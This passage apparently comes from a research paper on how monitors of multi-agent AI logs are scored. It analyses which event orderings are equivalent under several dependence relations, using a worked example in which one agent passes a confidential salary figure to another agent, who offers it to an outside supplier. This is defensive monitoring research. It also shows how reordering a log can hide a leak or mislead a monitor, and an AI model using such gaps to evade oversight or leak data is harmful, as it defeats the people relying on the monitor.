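Time order also affects how researchers score a monitor. Pramod and colleagues give credit only if the monitor's first alarm falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. For planted instructions, this window has a median length of two messages. Another agent's message can fall inside the window in one ordering of a merged log and outside it in an equivalent ordering, so an alarm raised on that message would earn credit in only one of them. Pramod and colleagues avoid part of this problem by placing each agent's window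 on that agent's own messages. A scorer could also use the happens-before order and require the alarm to come after the commitment and not after the completion.

The merged log doesn't show whether the multi-agent rule works in practice. It extends the formal model, and the benchmark's results don't depend on it.

### Eight events under each relation

Suppose two agents share the supplier report, and the joint log lists these events:

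1. a₁: A reads calendar.csv.
2. a₂: A reads salaries.csv, which contains the figure 4,200.
3. b₁: B reads contracts.csv and finds that the supplier's contract is about to expire.
4. b₂: B emails an outside lawyer: "Are you free this week?"
5. a₃: A sends B a note: "Offer 4,200."
6. b₃: B receives the note.
7. b₄: B emails the supplier and offers 4,200.
8. a₄: A creates an empty file called report.txt, as its instructions require.

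Each event is a separate turn, and only salaries.csv is confidential at the start. The note becomes confidential because A wrote it after reading the salaries. Suppose replays that removed or added one result at a time showed three influences: the salaries on the note, the contract on the email to the lawyer, and the note on the offer. The table shows which neighbouring events can swap and how many orders of the whole log are equivalent to the recorded one.

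| Neighbours | Environment | Traced use | Measured influence | Confidential exposure | Full exposure | Total order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| a₂, b₁ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| b₁, b₂ | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| b₂, a₃ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| a₃, b₃ | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| b₃, b₄ | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
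| b₄, a₄ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Equivalent orders | 20,160 | 1,680 | 840 | 784 | 35 | 1 |

Environment independence requires only that the note be sent before it is received, which allows half of the 40,320 possible orders. In many of them, B makes the offer before receiving the note, so the evidence of the leak disappears.

Traced use and measured influence keep the offer after the note, but they allow the email to the lawyer (b₂) to be moved after the note's arrival (b₃). The email doesn't quote the note, and adding the note to B's context didn't change what B wrote, so neither relation orders the two events. After the move, B appears to have written to two outsiders with a salary in its context, although it did so only once.

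Confidential exposure needs no replays and preserves what each outsider could have learned in all 784 orders. But it allows B to write to the lawyer before reading the contract, which would mislead a monitor trying to work out why B wrote. Full exposure prevents this by keeping each agent's four events in sequence. The two sequences can interleave in 70 ways, and A sends the note before B receives it in half of them.

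If A had requested the calendar and the salaries in the same turn, the number under full exposure would double to 70. A monitor that accounts for order effects would keep those two results in the order the software delivered them, so the number would stay at 35.
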